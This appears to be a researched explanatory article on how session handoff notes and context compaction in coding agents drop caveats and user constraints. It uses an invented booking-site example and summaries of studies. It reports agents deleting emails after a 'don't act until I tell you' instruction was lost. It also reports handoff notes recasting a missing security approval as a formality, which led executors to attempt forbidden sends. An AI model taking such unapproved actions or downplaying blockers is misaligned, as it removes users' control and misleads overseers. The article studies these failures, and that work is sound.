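# How session handoff summaries turn tentative decisions into settled assumptions in work with language models

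## How a project is carried from one session to the next

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. People increasingly use these models for work that lasts hours or weeks, especially writing software, and such work produces more text than a model can process at once. The usual remedy is to replace most of the text with a shorter account, called a *handoff note*, and have the model continue from there. Handoff notes keep long projects moving, but they also limit the information available later about earlier work, including whether a particular choice came from a test, a user's instruction or an unchecked guess.

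### Why a new session has only its text

Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in a single call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calls this maximum W. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, W is 1,000,000 tokens.

A coding assistant such as OpenAI's Codex consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, together called an *agent*. The program sends text to the model, which replies with either an answer or a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex's requests to the model are stateless, meaning that each one includes the conversation so far and the server does not rely on a stored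 copy. The user sees one continuing conversation, but the model reads the whole growing transcript afresh at every step. Ordinary use does not retrain the model, so anything it worked out earlier is available only if it is still in the transcript.

A *session* is one continuous run, from a fresh or reloaded context until that context closes or is replaced, so a session can end while the chat on the user's screen continues without a visible break. The *writing session* produces a handoff note, and the *receiving session* starts from it. The *raw record* is the full history of messages, actions and results.

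The receiving session gets some standing text besides the note. According to Bolin, Codex supplies a description of the model's file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the developer and the user, and the current directory. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads a system prompt (fixed instructions on behaviour and tool use) before anything else. The model can learn the project's history only from the handoff note and whatever it can find in the files.

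It also has nobody to ask. The writing session was a series of calls on a particular text, and once that text goes out of use no process is left running that could explain what a phrase in the note meant. Tirmazi and colleagues express this by treating compaction, the most common way of producing a note, as a one-way message:

answer = Int(Cond(X), q)

Here X is the history; Cond is the summariser, which must produce a message no longer than a fixed budget B; q is a question that comes up later; and Int is the later model call that tries to answer q. Cond runs before q arrives, and Int never receives X. Suppose q is "did anyone test this, or was it a guess?" Int cannot answer unless the summary happens to cover that point or the files settle it. In principle, somebody who kept the raw record could reload it and ask the model q there, but deployed agents do not routinely do this, mainly because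 of the cost.

### Compaction

*Compaction* replaces a long working history with a shorter version so that work can continue. Details differ between tools, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The agent counts the tokens in use, n, and compares them with a trigger. If the trigger is a fraction θ of the window, compaction starts when n ≥ θW.
2. The agent sends the history to a model together with a prompt that requests a summary. By default this is usually the same model that has been doing the work.
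3. The agent drops the history from the model's input and puts the summary in its place, alongside the system prompt and, in some tools, a few messages kept word for word.
4. The model continues from the shorter text, which grows until it reaches the trigger again. The next summariser then works from the earlier summary plus whatever has happened since.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger for compaction at 90–95% of the context window. Codex starts at 90%, or 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, according to a reading of its source code in *Codex Compression (Compaction)* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026); users can lower this limit but not raise it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has the same default and lets developers add their own instructions for the summary. GitHub's Copilot CLI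 starts at about 80% so that the agent can keep working while the model writes the summary in the background. Anthropic's interface uses a number of tokens instead of a percentage, with a minimum of 50,000 according to AWS's *Compaction*. It also has an on-demand mode that lets the developer's program choose when to compact, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes.

Automatic triggers depend on the length of the history, which has little to do with whether the work has reached a sensible stopping point. Codex can compact before it processes a new user message or in the middle of a task, between two actions. Tirmazi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a fix to an error in a file called main.py. The model reads the file, reports that it sees the issue on line 42, patches it and runs the tests. The long test output pushes the history past the trigger, and compaction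 starts before the model has responded to the results. If the summary keeps the fix but leaves out the test details, the next session inherits a patch with no record of whether it works.

Some tools also shorten the history without summarising it. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can replace the results of old actions with placeholders while keeping the actions' names and inputs. The model's comments on a result may then remain after the result itself is gone. Salle and colleagues also implemented a variant that removes the model's older reasoning text before passing the history to the summariser. Any doubt that appeared only in that text is therefore missing from the summariser's input.

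Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents often store the full transcript but afterwards send the model only the compacted version. They estimate the cost of instead writing a new summary from the full history for each user query. At Claude Fable 5's prices, reading an 800,000-token history costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5 and takes about 26 minutes. Caching could cut the reading cost but not the writing cost or time. A cheaper option, which Salle and colleagues built into OpenCode, is to save the history to a file and state its location in the summary. The model can then look things up, but only if something in the summary gives it a reason to.

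### What survives word for word in Codex

A summary may state an instruction more loosely or more firmly than the user did, so it matters whether compaction keeps the user's own words. Codex mostly keeps them, within limits that depend on which company's model it runs on.

With OpenAI's models, Codex has an OpenAI server compact the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the server returns all the user messages, followed by a single compaction item. With other companies' models, Codex compacts the conversation locally. On sam-saffron-jarvis's reading, it keeps the most recent user messages, up to a total of 20,000 tokens, and puts the summary after them. Early instructions in a long project can fall outside that limit.

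The local path does not protect the model's own statements in this way. If the model wrote "I'll assume for now that the input is sorted", only the summary's version of that sentence survives. Users of OpenAI's models cannot inspect that version, because the compaction item is encrypted and, according to OpenAI, not meant for people to interpret. Anthropic's compaction block, by contrast, contains ordinary text that developers can read.

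### What the prompts request

Salle and colleagues reprint the prompt that OpenCode used in their work. It calls for a "detailed but concise" summary of whatever would help continue the conversation, including what was done, what is in progress, which files are changing, what comes next, "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist", and "important technical decisions and why they were made".

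Codex's local prompt, as sam-saffron-jarvis reproduces it, is more explicit about who will read the summary. It asks the model to "create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The summary should cover progress and "key decisions made", important context, constraints or preferences, the remaining steps, and any data or references the next model needs. An earlier Codex prompt, in a July 2025 commit by aibrahim-oai (2025), had separate entries for "key instructions or design decisions given by the user" and for the AI's main actions. The newer prompt doesn't separate them, so a decision the user insisted on and one the model made in passing can end up under the same heading.

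Both current prompts have a place for constraints, and OpenCode's also has one for reasons, which are more useful if someone later wants to revisit a decision. Neither instructs the model to identify which decisions are provisional or which statements it has checked, though a model may do so anyway. The prompts also encourage brevity and continuing with the task. A summarising prompt in Anthropic's developer kit, which Anthropic has since deprecated in favour of compaction on its servers, instructed the model to "write in a way that enables immediate resumption of the task". Developers can substitute their own prompt in Anthropic's current system, but it replaces the default completely, so a prompt that requested only caveats would lose the default's other requests.

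By default, OpenCode puts the summary into a fresh context with the system prompt and an instruction to continue. Codex's local path puts a preamble before the summary, stating that "another language model started to solve this problem" and instructing the receiving model to "build on the work that has already been done and avoid duplicating work". The preamble ends with an instruction to use the summary "to assist with your own analysis", which leaves some room for independent judgement. However, rechecking an inherited decision looks a lot like duplicated work, and the preamble makes no exception for it.

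Codex inserts the local summary into the model's input as a *user* message. Every message in the input has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in OpenAI's interface, from most to least weight, as system, developer, user and assistant. The assistant role holds the model's own earlier output, so a choice that first appeared there comes back in the role that normally holds the user's words, which carries more weight. How much this matters in practice is unclear, because the preamble identifies the text as another model's work and other companies' models may weigh roles differently.

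### What a note looks like

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) includes two summaries from a demonstration in which Claude works through five customer-support tickets. Navid deliberately set the compaction trigger low, at 5,000 tokens, and the first compaction condensed 15 messages into a summary of at most 758 tokens. This summary restates the task, lists the two finished tickets with their category, priority and team, records some observations about the tools, and names the next step.

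The model wrote the second summary after finishing four tickets, when it had fetched the fifth but not yet acted on it. In the fifth ticket, a customer has locked herself out of her account. The model proposes a priority of "medium, or high since she is locked out", and writes of the knowledge base that "there may be no lockout-specific entry". This wording leaves both points open. A few lines later, the model lists valid team names as fact, with no indication of where they came from. The list may well be right, but the model in the next session can't tell from the summary how the list was obtained.

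A statement's *epistemic status* is how well supported it is and how anyone knows it. These plain-text summaries have no separate field for epistemic status, so they convey it only through wording, with a *hedge* such as "may be" or a *caveat* that limits when a decision holds. Dropping a few words is enough to change it.

### Progress files and memory stores

Compaction happens within a run of work. When somebody returns to a project days after a run ends, the note is more often a *progress file*, an ordinary document kept with the project, or a briefing that a person pastes into a new chat. The model or a person can write this note at any time, such as at the end of a task, not only when the context window is nearly full. Anyone with access to the project can open and correct it. The two methods also work together. For example, Inspect can warn the model shortly before compaction to save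 material to a memory tool.

A *memory store* is a database of short statements extracted from past conversations. Typically, software picks out statements that seem worth keeping, then later retrieves those that seem relevant to a new conversation and adds them to the model's input.

| | Compaction summary | Progress file or briefing | Memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | A model, at the agent's request | The model or a person | Usually a model, during or after a conversation |
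| Moment | At a token trigger or on command | Whenever the writer chooses | Whenever the software finds something to keep |
| Length | Hundreds of tokens to many thousands | Up to the writer | Often a sentence per entry |
| Who can inspect it | The developer or user, unless the provider encrypts it | Anyone with access to the project | Depends on the product |
| Raw record | Often in storage, no longer sent to the model | Separate from the file; may or may not survive | May survive as chat history, apart from the entry |

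Of the three, the memory store loses the most detail because its entries are short. Suppose a user says, "Let's go with SQLite for now, we can look at it again once we know how many people will be writing to it." A compaction summary or a progress file has room for the whole sentence, but a memory store may keep only "The project uses SQLite". Months later, the software may retrieve that line for a conversation where nobody remembers the condition.

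## How a tentative decision becomes a settled premise

A handoff note can describe a project accurately and still mislead the model that reads it. This tends to happen when the note records a choice but not how firm it was. Later sessions add to the problem by building on that choice.

### An invented example: the booking site

Suppose a music teacher in Madrid who gives lessons by video asks a coding agent to build a booking site. In the first session, the model must choose how to store appointment times in the database. It could save local time, such as "14 March, 15:00", with no time zone, or it could convert every time to UTC, the common reference clock, and save each customer's time zone too. The model writes: "I'll store appointment times as local time for now, assuming all your customers are in one time zone. If they aren't, we should use UTC and save each customer's zone."

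The teacher replies with a question about the calendar's colours and never confirms the assumption. The session ends, and the handoff note contains the line "times are stored as local time".

In session two, the model reads the note and adds reminders, which go out 24 hours before the stored time. In session three, it adds billing, including a missed-lesson fee for customers who haven't joined 15 minutes after the stored start time. Both features now rely on a claim about the customers that nobody has checked.

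The note leaves out the reason for the choice, so if the teacher later mentions a student in Lisbon, nothing in the note connects that news to the database. It also drops the words "for now", which makes a temporary measure look like a fixed feature of the site. And it omits the rejected alternative, UTC, so a later model would have to think of UTC itself to realise that there had been a choice. One extra sentence would have prevented all three omissions, and a later section gives a better version of the note. But the reminder and billing code also came to depend on the choice, and once that code exists, correcting the note is not enough to fix the site.

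These losses don't always occur together. A summariser might have written "times are stored as local time because all customers are in one time zone". That keeps the reason but states an assumption as fact. This is arguably worse than giving no reason, since a reader who sees an explanation has less cause to look for one. Experiments covered later measure how often models rewrite hedges this way.

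The line in the original note is true, so checking it against the code would turn up no error. In session one, the model had checked that the site stores local time, because it wrote the code, but had only assumed that all the customers share a time zone. The note includes only the checked statement, even though the design works properly only if the assumption holds.

By session three, the shared time zone is a *settled premise*, meaning that later work relies on it without checking it again. No project could get far if every session reopened every earlier decision, and many settled premises rest on good evidence. But nobody learned anything about the customers between sessions one and three. The assumption became more firmly established only because the model kept building on it.

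People do this too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, a US Senate committee found that intelligence assessments had built on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", a practice called "layering".

### Why noticing the assumption may come too late

Suppose a customer in Lisbon, which is an hour behind Madrid, books the 15:00 lesson. She joins at 15:00 Lisbon time, which is 16:00 in Madrid. The billing code has already charged her for missing the lesson, 45 minutes before she expected it to start. After she complains, the cause is clear to both the teacher and the model.

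In session one, the fix would have been a different type of database field and one extra field for the customer's time zone. Now the model also has to change the reminder schedule, the fee rule and the times on the booking page. Existing bookings are even harder to fix, because the database holds "15:00" without showing whether the customer meant Madrid or Lisbon time, so somebody has to ask the customers. Finding the affected code also takes some work, because the reminder code subtracts 24 hours and has no reference to time zones.

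*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) provides some evidence on this kind of repair. It describes a tool that lists the unstated choices in generated code and links each one to the lines it governs. When a developer changes a choice, the tool rewrites only those lines. This altered less code than less targeted methods did, but Wu found that the tool needed better ways to handle cascading edits, where one change makes others necessary. Wu tested it on single programming tasks, not on projects that had grown over several sessions.

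*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to the booking site example. It had 15 models build programs for 36 problems, split into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and its own earlier code, but none of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a search tool for Python files and only later learns that the tool must also handle other languages. If the agent has built Python-specific logic into the whole program, it then has to do a series of rewrites that a more flexible first design would avoid.

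No agent passed all the tests at every stage of any problem, and the average cost per stage rose 2.2-fold from the first stage to the last. This increase doesn't measure the cost of reversing a bad choice, because the programs also grew and the requirements accumulated. But the design shows how a decision can constrain later work even without a misleading summary, because the decision remains in the code, usually without the reason for it.

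### Confidence laundering

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a general account of the loss in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. They study systems whose components pass work to one another, for example when a model chooses a search query and a search tool runs it. They define an *uncertain decision handoff* as one in which a component commits to a decision under uncertainty and passes the result to another component, which reasons or acts on it. They distinguish this from merely sharing information, because the receiver takes over responsibility for the next step. A handoff note between sessions fits the definition, although Shi and colleagues don't study such notes.

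Before the handoff, the first component has a *distribution* over possible outputs, that is, a probability for each option. Shi and colleagues call this distribution π and write the interface between the components as a function Φ that turns it into a single output:

y* = Φ(π)

If Φ selects the most probable option, very different distributions can produce the same y*. Shi and colleagues call this a *many-to-one projection*. In their example, one agent gives three search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both send the first query, so the search tool receives the same input from each, with no indication that the second agent was nearly undecided.

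On the booking site, the model would have written the same local-time code and the same line in the note, "times are stored as local time", whether it had put the odds in favour of local time over UTC at 51 to 49 or at 99 to 1.

One way to put a size on the loss is *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The 51/49 choice has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, about the same as a coin toss, and the 99/1 choice has about 0.08 bits. The bare line in the note has an entropy of zero in both cases because it names only one option. Shi and colleagues present this as a simple illustration of what is lost, not a full measure of it.

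The receiver therefore can't recover the original odds from y* alone. Any estimate of reliability that uses only y* must be the same for both distributions. The receiver might notice that a design looks risky, but it would then be making a new judgement rather than inheriting the earlier one. Shi and colleagues call this *re-estimation*.

*Confidence laundering* is their term for the effect on the receiver. A fragile decision is easier to trust too much when it arrives in a tidy, usable form. One of their examples closely resembles a handoff note. An agent has to find the birthplace of the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight*. The search results mention two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, and the agent may be unsure which one the question means. It passes on "Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack. Hans Zimmer was born in Germany," which gives the next component no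 sign that there was a second composer.

### Why they think a confidence score is too little

Shi and colleagues accept that attaching a number to each decision, such as "local time, 60% confident", helps when a risk is simple. But they argue that a single number doesn't show where the doubt comes from or how to respond to it. On the booking site, 60% might mean that the model doesn't know where the customers live, in which case it should ask the teacher, or that it is unsure how the database handles dates, which it could test. Scores are also hard to combine across several steps when the steps involve different kinds of doubt.

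A written explanation can identify the doubt, but Shi and colleagues point out that its effect depends on phrasing and that the confidence it expresses may not match how often the model is right. They propose passing on *latent uncertainty*, by which they mean information about doubt in the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They describe three ways of doing so:

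- A small separate program, called a *probe*, can read the hidden states and produce a risk score. This is simple, but it reduces the information to a single number again.
- The system can encode the uncertainty as a few *soft-prompt vectors*, which are numerical inputs that the next model processes alongside its ordinary text.
- The system can pass some of the internal state directly to the next model.

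### What their experiments tested

The paper is mainly a position paper, and its experiments are a limited check on the argument. Shi and colleagues ran Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. They withheld the dataset's supporting documents, so the model had to write a search query, read the web results and answer.

To measure uncertainty, they ran the whole process 20 times for each question and grouped answers with the same meaning. They counted the model as fairly certain if nearly all the answers fell into one group, and as uncertain if the answers were spread over many. They based these labels on the entropy of the groups.

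They first found that a receiver couldn't infer uncertainty from the difficulty of the question. In a sample of 200 questions from each of HotpotQA's three difficulty levels, the share with high uncertainty was 78% for easy questions, 82% for medium and 77% for hard.

They then compared four kinds of handoff. In each, a predictor received the model's answer, sometimes with further information, and had to judge whether the model had been uncertain. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case as riskier than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing would score 0.5.

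| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and information from hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The order matches their argument, and the weak result for the answer alone is good evidence that a committed output hides much of the doubt behind it. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because, unlike AUROC, accuracy can be high for a predictor that always gives the same answer. If this test had the same mix of questions as the difficulty analysis, always answering "uncertain" would have been right about 79% of the time.

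Written descriptions closed about two thirds of the AUROC gap between the bare answer and the hidden states, which is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on text. Shi and colleagues give little detail on how they produced the descriptions, so better ones might have closed more.

These results concern whether a predictor can detect uncertainty. They don't show that a model will respond to a warning by checking the decision or asking a question. Shi and colleagues also include a chart in which several models are less overconfident when they receive an uncertainty signal. This is more relevant to laundering, but the text doesn't explain how overconfidence was measured. None of the experiments involves a coding project, a summary or a second session.

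### What a written note can carry

Most handoff notes, such as progress files and readable summaries, can't carry a model's hidden states (its internal numbers) because they are written in words. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may require access to those states and compatible models on both sides. A project that moves from one company's model to another's would have neither.

OpenAI's encrypted compaction item might be a partial exception. OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", and according to guidance in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on its developer forum, the item preserves the model's "latent understanding". Neither description is specific enough to show whether doubts about a decision survive.

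Unlike the interfaces in Shi and colleagues' argument, a written note can record uncertainty. A search tool needs one query, and the booking site's code needs one way to store times, but the note could easily have included "not confirmed with the teacher". The receiving session can also check whether the assumption is true instead of only estimating how sure the earlier model was. On the booking site, this would take one question to the teacher, but the model needs some reason to ask it.

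A writer with room for a caveat may still leave it out, at least when the writer is a person. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, ran online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. Others heard either the original or a retelling and reported what they believed. Retelling removed 34% of the information about what the forecast predicted, but 91% of the information about how reliable it was.

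Length didn't explain the difference. The longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals, and fewer than 30% of them mentioned reliability. The speakers could recall the forecast's reliability when asked, but it mostly didn't come to mind while they were speaking. An on-screen reminder to communicate both the prediction and its reliability eliminated the difference in loss. The reminder may not work as well on a summarising model, which has the transcript available, as it did on people speaking from memory. The result is still a reason to check what instructions summary prompts contain, and the default prompts in Codex and OpenCode contain none about epistemic status.

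### Assumptions that nobody stated

In the booking example, the model stated its assumption, and a more careful summary would have kept it. If the model had instead created a time field with no time zone without saying so, the record would contain no caveat, and even a summary that reproduced every sentence of the conversation would give no warning.

Wu defines an *implicit assumption* as one that the prompt doesn't state but the code behaves as though it holds, where at least one alternative would also have satisfied the prompt but produced meaningfully different behaviour. The time field meets all three conditions. The teacher asked only for a booking site, the code treats everyone as being in the same time zone, and a version with time zones would behave differently for the customer in Lisbon.

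Such assumptions turn up even in short programs. In one of Wu's examples, GPT-4o was asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. Its seven-line solution returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, stopped at the first matching pair, and returned an empty list if there was none. The request specified none of this. Wu's benchmark contains 676 implicit assumptions across 180 programming tasks, an average of 3.8 per task, with at least two in each. Wu used deliberately ambiguous prompts, so the average may be lower for more carefully specified work.

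A human developer might have raised some of these questions before writing any code. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that going straight from a prompt to a program skips the stages where people usually clarify a request, and that the result can be "plausible but wrong". Wu also cites an earlier benchmark, HumanEvalComm, in which models given incomplete or inconsistent requirements usually wrote code instead of asking questions.

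Finding the assumptions afterwards is possible but unreliable. Wu scored how well systems extracted assumptions using F1, which combines the share of real assumptions a system finds with the share of its reported assumptions that are real, and has a maximum of 1. The best setup using openly available models scored 0.66 when it had to identify the same design decision as the reference list.

The boundary between stated and unstated assumptions isn't always clear. A model might raise the time-zone question only in its reasoning text, which some tools remove before they write the summary. In a later session, a model can see from the booking site's code that the time field has no zone, but it can't tell whether the earlier model considered UTC and rejected it or never thought about time zones.

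## How caveats are dropped or lose their force

The booking site's handoff note lost the condition that all the customers share a time zone. But a caveat can also stay in the note and have no effect on later work. If the note had said "times are stored as local time; customers' time zones might be worth confirming at some point", a later model could have acknowledged the caveat and still built the billing feature without confirming the time zones. A prompt that keeps more caveats in the summary would not prevent this.

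### What summaries of real coding sessions leave out

Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions with at least one compaction each from SWE-chat, a dataset of real conversations between people and coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 read the conversation up to the compaction and listed the 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied. It then separately judged, from the summary alone, whether each constraint would still be available to an agent continuing the work.

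The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, but the losses were very uneven:

| Kind of constraint | Example | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

Some of these categories are small: the process figure, for example, is 14 of 39 instructions. When Salle and colleagues repeated the judging with GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall loss rose from 19% to 24.5%, and process instructions and scope exclusions swapped ranks. Both were still far more likely to be lost than feature requirements.

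Process instructions are among those that summaries lose most often. They include requests like "check with me before you build on this," which could stop an assumption from becoming settled.

Salle and colleagues also ran a controlled test with ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which an agent has to write its own version of a program that it can run but not read. The task prompt sets three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation that isn't a wrapper around the old one. These rules appear only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent has them only if the summary restates them.

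On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. This happened even though the summary prompt explicitly requests constraints that should persist. The models differed a lot:

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

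These differences between models probably account for part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93. At the study's lowest compaction trigger, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the later summaries come mostly from the models that drop the most rules.

The counts look sound. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the automated judge's verdicts, and the labels mostly matched. Where they differed, the judge's verdict was usually more lenient, so the true losses may be slightly higher than the counts.

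Little of this showed in the agents' scores. Salle and colleagues raised the token count that triggers compaction from 160,000 to 380,000, which cut GPT-5.4's compactions from about 15 per run to two. Scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored only 0.38 at the lowest threshold on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce the results of research papers. Its score was about 0.60 once the threshold reached 260,000 tokens.

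### Why the choice survives and the reservation doesn't

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's ability to reread its files. Its progress is saved there, so it can recover most of what it needs after a compaction. But a rule against using the internet exists only in the conversation, and if the summary omits it, the agent can't find it anywhere else in the project.

This explains why the work survives, but not quite why the *summaries* keep feature requirements more reliably than constraints. The judge in the SWE-chat test found 94% of the feature requirements in the summaries without seeing any files. A summariser that used its space well would leave out what the files already contain and keep what they don't. Salle and colleagues offer a second hypothesis that fits better, which is that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and many constraints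 are needed only to continue it *correctly*. If both explanations are right, a feature requirement can survive in either the summary or the code, while a rule about how to work can survive at best only in the summary.

On the booking site, the choice of local time is in the code, but the caveat that this choice depends on where the customers live was in one sentence of the conversation. A model adding reminders has to know the format of the stored times, but it can write the code without knowing the caveat. Compaction is therefore likely to keep the choice and often drop the caveat.

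This is an inference from the study, not one of its findings. Salle and colleagues counted constraints that users had stated, and told the extracting model to exclude anything that only the agent had said. Summaries may well preserve a model's passing reservations less reliably than a user's instructions, since the usual summary prompts don't request them, but none of these studies measured this.

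Two experiments cover text that the model wrote for itself. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted most of an agent's older reasoning as it worked but kept its actions and their results. The average score on 260 tasks rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. The researchers also found that the risk of the agent later re-deriving something, reasoning further or replanning was 67.3% when some of its plans or conclusions existed only in the reasoning, and 36.2% once code, files or tool results contained them.

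This supports the idea that written-out work can replace the reasoning behind it, at least for continuing the task. But code usually contains the conclusion without the doubts behind it.

In the other experiment, Salle and colleagues removed older reasoning before the summariser saw the history. GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were unaffected. GPT-5.4's reasoning therefore seems to have contained something useful that the summariser couldn't get from the actions and results. The test used only three papers with two runs each, and it doesn't show whether the missing material was plans, facts or doubts.

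Caveats also go missing from summaries of factual claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared research abstracts with models' summaries of them. Summaries by several models, including ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, were much more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. Summaries by Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no significant difference, so shortening a text doesn't inevitably make its conclusions more general.

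### A controlled test of dropped instructions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied *side constraints*, their term for instructions that govern how a model carries out a task and continue to apply later in the session, such as "show me the draft before sending anything". Removing one leaves the task's goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable.

They inserted 15 such constraints, one at a time, into long histories of everyday chats, tool-using agent runs and research runs. Most were about 100,000 tokens. After compaction, another model judged whether the constraint was still present, and on average only 17% survived.

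That average includes two methods that don't write summaries, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes less important words. Both kept almost nothing, and without them the average is about 23%. Results also varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, using a prompt with a heading for constraints, kept 98% in research runs and 6.7% in chats.

The chat histories are the least realistic part of the test, since each one joins about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date, although the inserted text did begin "For the rest of this session". The research runs at 100,000 tokens did not have to be joined, and the open-weight models still kept at most 19.6% of the constraints in them.

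Wang, Zhang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints already present in GitHub issues, along with the coding runs that had tried to resolve those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. The figure for SWE-chat was 81%, but the two studies counted different things and used different summarisers. Salle and colleagues included feature requirements, which summaries nearly always keep. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, while the GitHub test used smaller or older open-weight models. In both studies, instructions about how to work were especially likely to be lost. Process constraints also had the lowest average survival in the inserted-constraint test.

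Whether a constraint survived also depended on the length of the history and where the constraint appeared in it. The summaries were only a few hundred tokens long, whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so longer histories had to be cut more heavily. In the agent runs, the survival rate reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. Most summarising models also kept a constraint more often when it appeared late, closer to the request for a summary. This puts provisional choices like the one on the booking site at greater risk, because they tend to come near the start of a project.

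They tested a separate list as a remedy. A small model reads each user message and adds any lasting constraint to the list, which the software attaches to the summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints. However, the small model's instructions limit it to constraints in the user's messages, so the list would not have included the booking model's own remark about time zones.

### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

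Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a lost instruction had visible consequences. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a delete tool that required no approval. After 100,000 tokens the software compacted the history, and a scripted user told the agent to carry on, using phrases such as "Keep going."

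The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. In one case, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%). The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued five times, so the comparison depends on just five summaries that kept the instruction.

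Other results show a weaker link between a summary dropping a rule and the agent breaking it. Salle and colleagues looked at ProgramBench runs where the agent hadn't broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule between one summary and the next in 0.6% of cases when the summary had dropped it and 0.3% when the summary had kept it. In SWE-chat, among rules that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of those the summary had dropped and 19% of those it had kept. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping the rules caused agents to break them. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations on ProgramBench came before any compaction.

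The link is weak partly because models often do the right thing without the instruction. In the GitHub test, one method kept only 0.8% of the constraints, yet a model working from the result still chose the compliant answer 80% of the time when given two options. A dropped caveat matters most when the model's default behaviour is wrong, as in the inbox case, where "keep going" can be read as permission. Similarly, a model working on the booking site would naturally build on the existing time format.

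Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with inbox deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the agent asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

### When the caveat stays but stops nothing

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *constraint drift* for what happens when a safety rule loses its "operational force" as agents work together. The rule may still appear in the prompt or summary, but it no longer governs the action that matters.

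Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to such rules at a handoff. In one of their invented office tasks, a user wants a document sent to an outside company before a deadline. Sending it requires a security review, and the approval is missing. Each run, or episode, has three stages:

1. A reviewer model with access to all the information identifies the missing approval.
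2. A model writes a handoff note under conditions that Sun and colleagues vary.
3. Another model, the executor, reads the note and chooses an action. It can't see the full policy.

In the example, the note described the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

Sun and colleagues call an unresolved condition of this kind a *blocker*. They describe it with four fields: that work must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Their main experiment had 1,296 episodes, and the reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all of them. These are some of the results:

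| How the note treated the blocker | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it in directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the unresolved approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

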